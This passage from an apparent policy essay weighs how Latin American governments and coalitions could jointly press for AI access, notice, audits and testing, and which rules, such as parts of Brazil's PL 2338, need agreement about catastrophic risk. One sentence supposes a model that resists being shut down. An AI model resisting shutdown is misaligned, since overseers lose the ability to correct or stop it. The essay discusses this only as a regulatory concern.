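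Neither grouping was set up to stop its members from asking for better AI contracts, but both give some governments a reason to take their requests to Washington separately. This has not obviously worked for AI so far, since the four Pax Silica members were still having trouble getting Mythos in September. A Chilean minister could therefore support a joint request for access and notice without leaving Pax Silica or quarrelling with anyone. Chile's AI centre has endorsed a paper calling for technological sovereignty and cooperation among countries of the South, so institutions do not always divide along the same lines as their governments.

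A small coalition may work better at first than a regional one. If Brazil, Chile and Uruguay agreed on contract terms, other countries could copy the text later, after a change of government. If the three waited for all of Latin America to agree, an election in any one country could undo the work.

### Which policies need agreement about catastrophe

The strongest joint programme is notice, audits and testing, because each group has its own reasons to want them. If everyone knew that AI could never cause a catastrophe, sovereignty critics would still want exit rights, cloud competition and prompt notice of intrusions, and a testing institute would still be useful for schools and courts. Safety advocates would still want incident reports, independent tests and offices that can work without AI even if nobody minded who owned the technology, but they would lose most of their interest in cloud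 competition. Each side would also support the other's remaining requests when doing so required little sacrifice.

Both groups could support some parts of PL 2338 but not others. They can agree on documentation and incident reporting even if they disagree completely about superintelligence. But a duty to prove that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, or will not resist being shut down, makes sense only to someone who thinks those dangers are likely enough to justify the delay and expense.

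Limits on the largest training runs and bans on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models also require that agreement. Under these policies, critics would give up faster progress or independence from foreign suppliers in return for protection against something that may never happen. A coalition can postpone this choice, as the Globethics paper does. Its signatories call for open models developed in the region and special accountability for frontier systems, but they don't explain what should happen if an open model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. This approach works only while LatamGPT and similar models stay far from the frontier.
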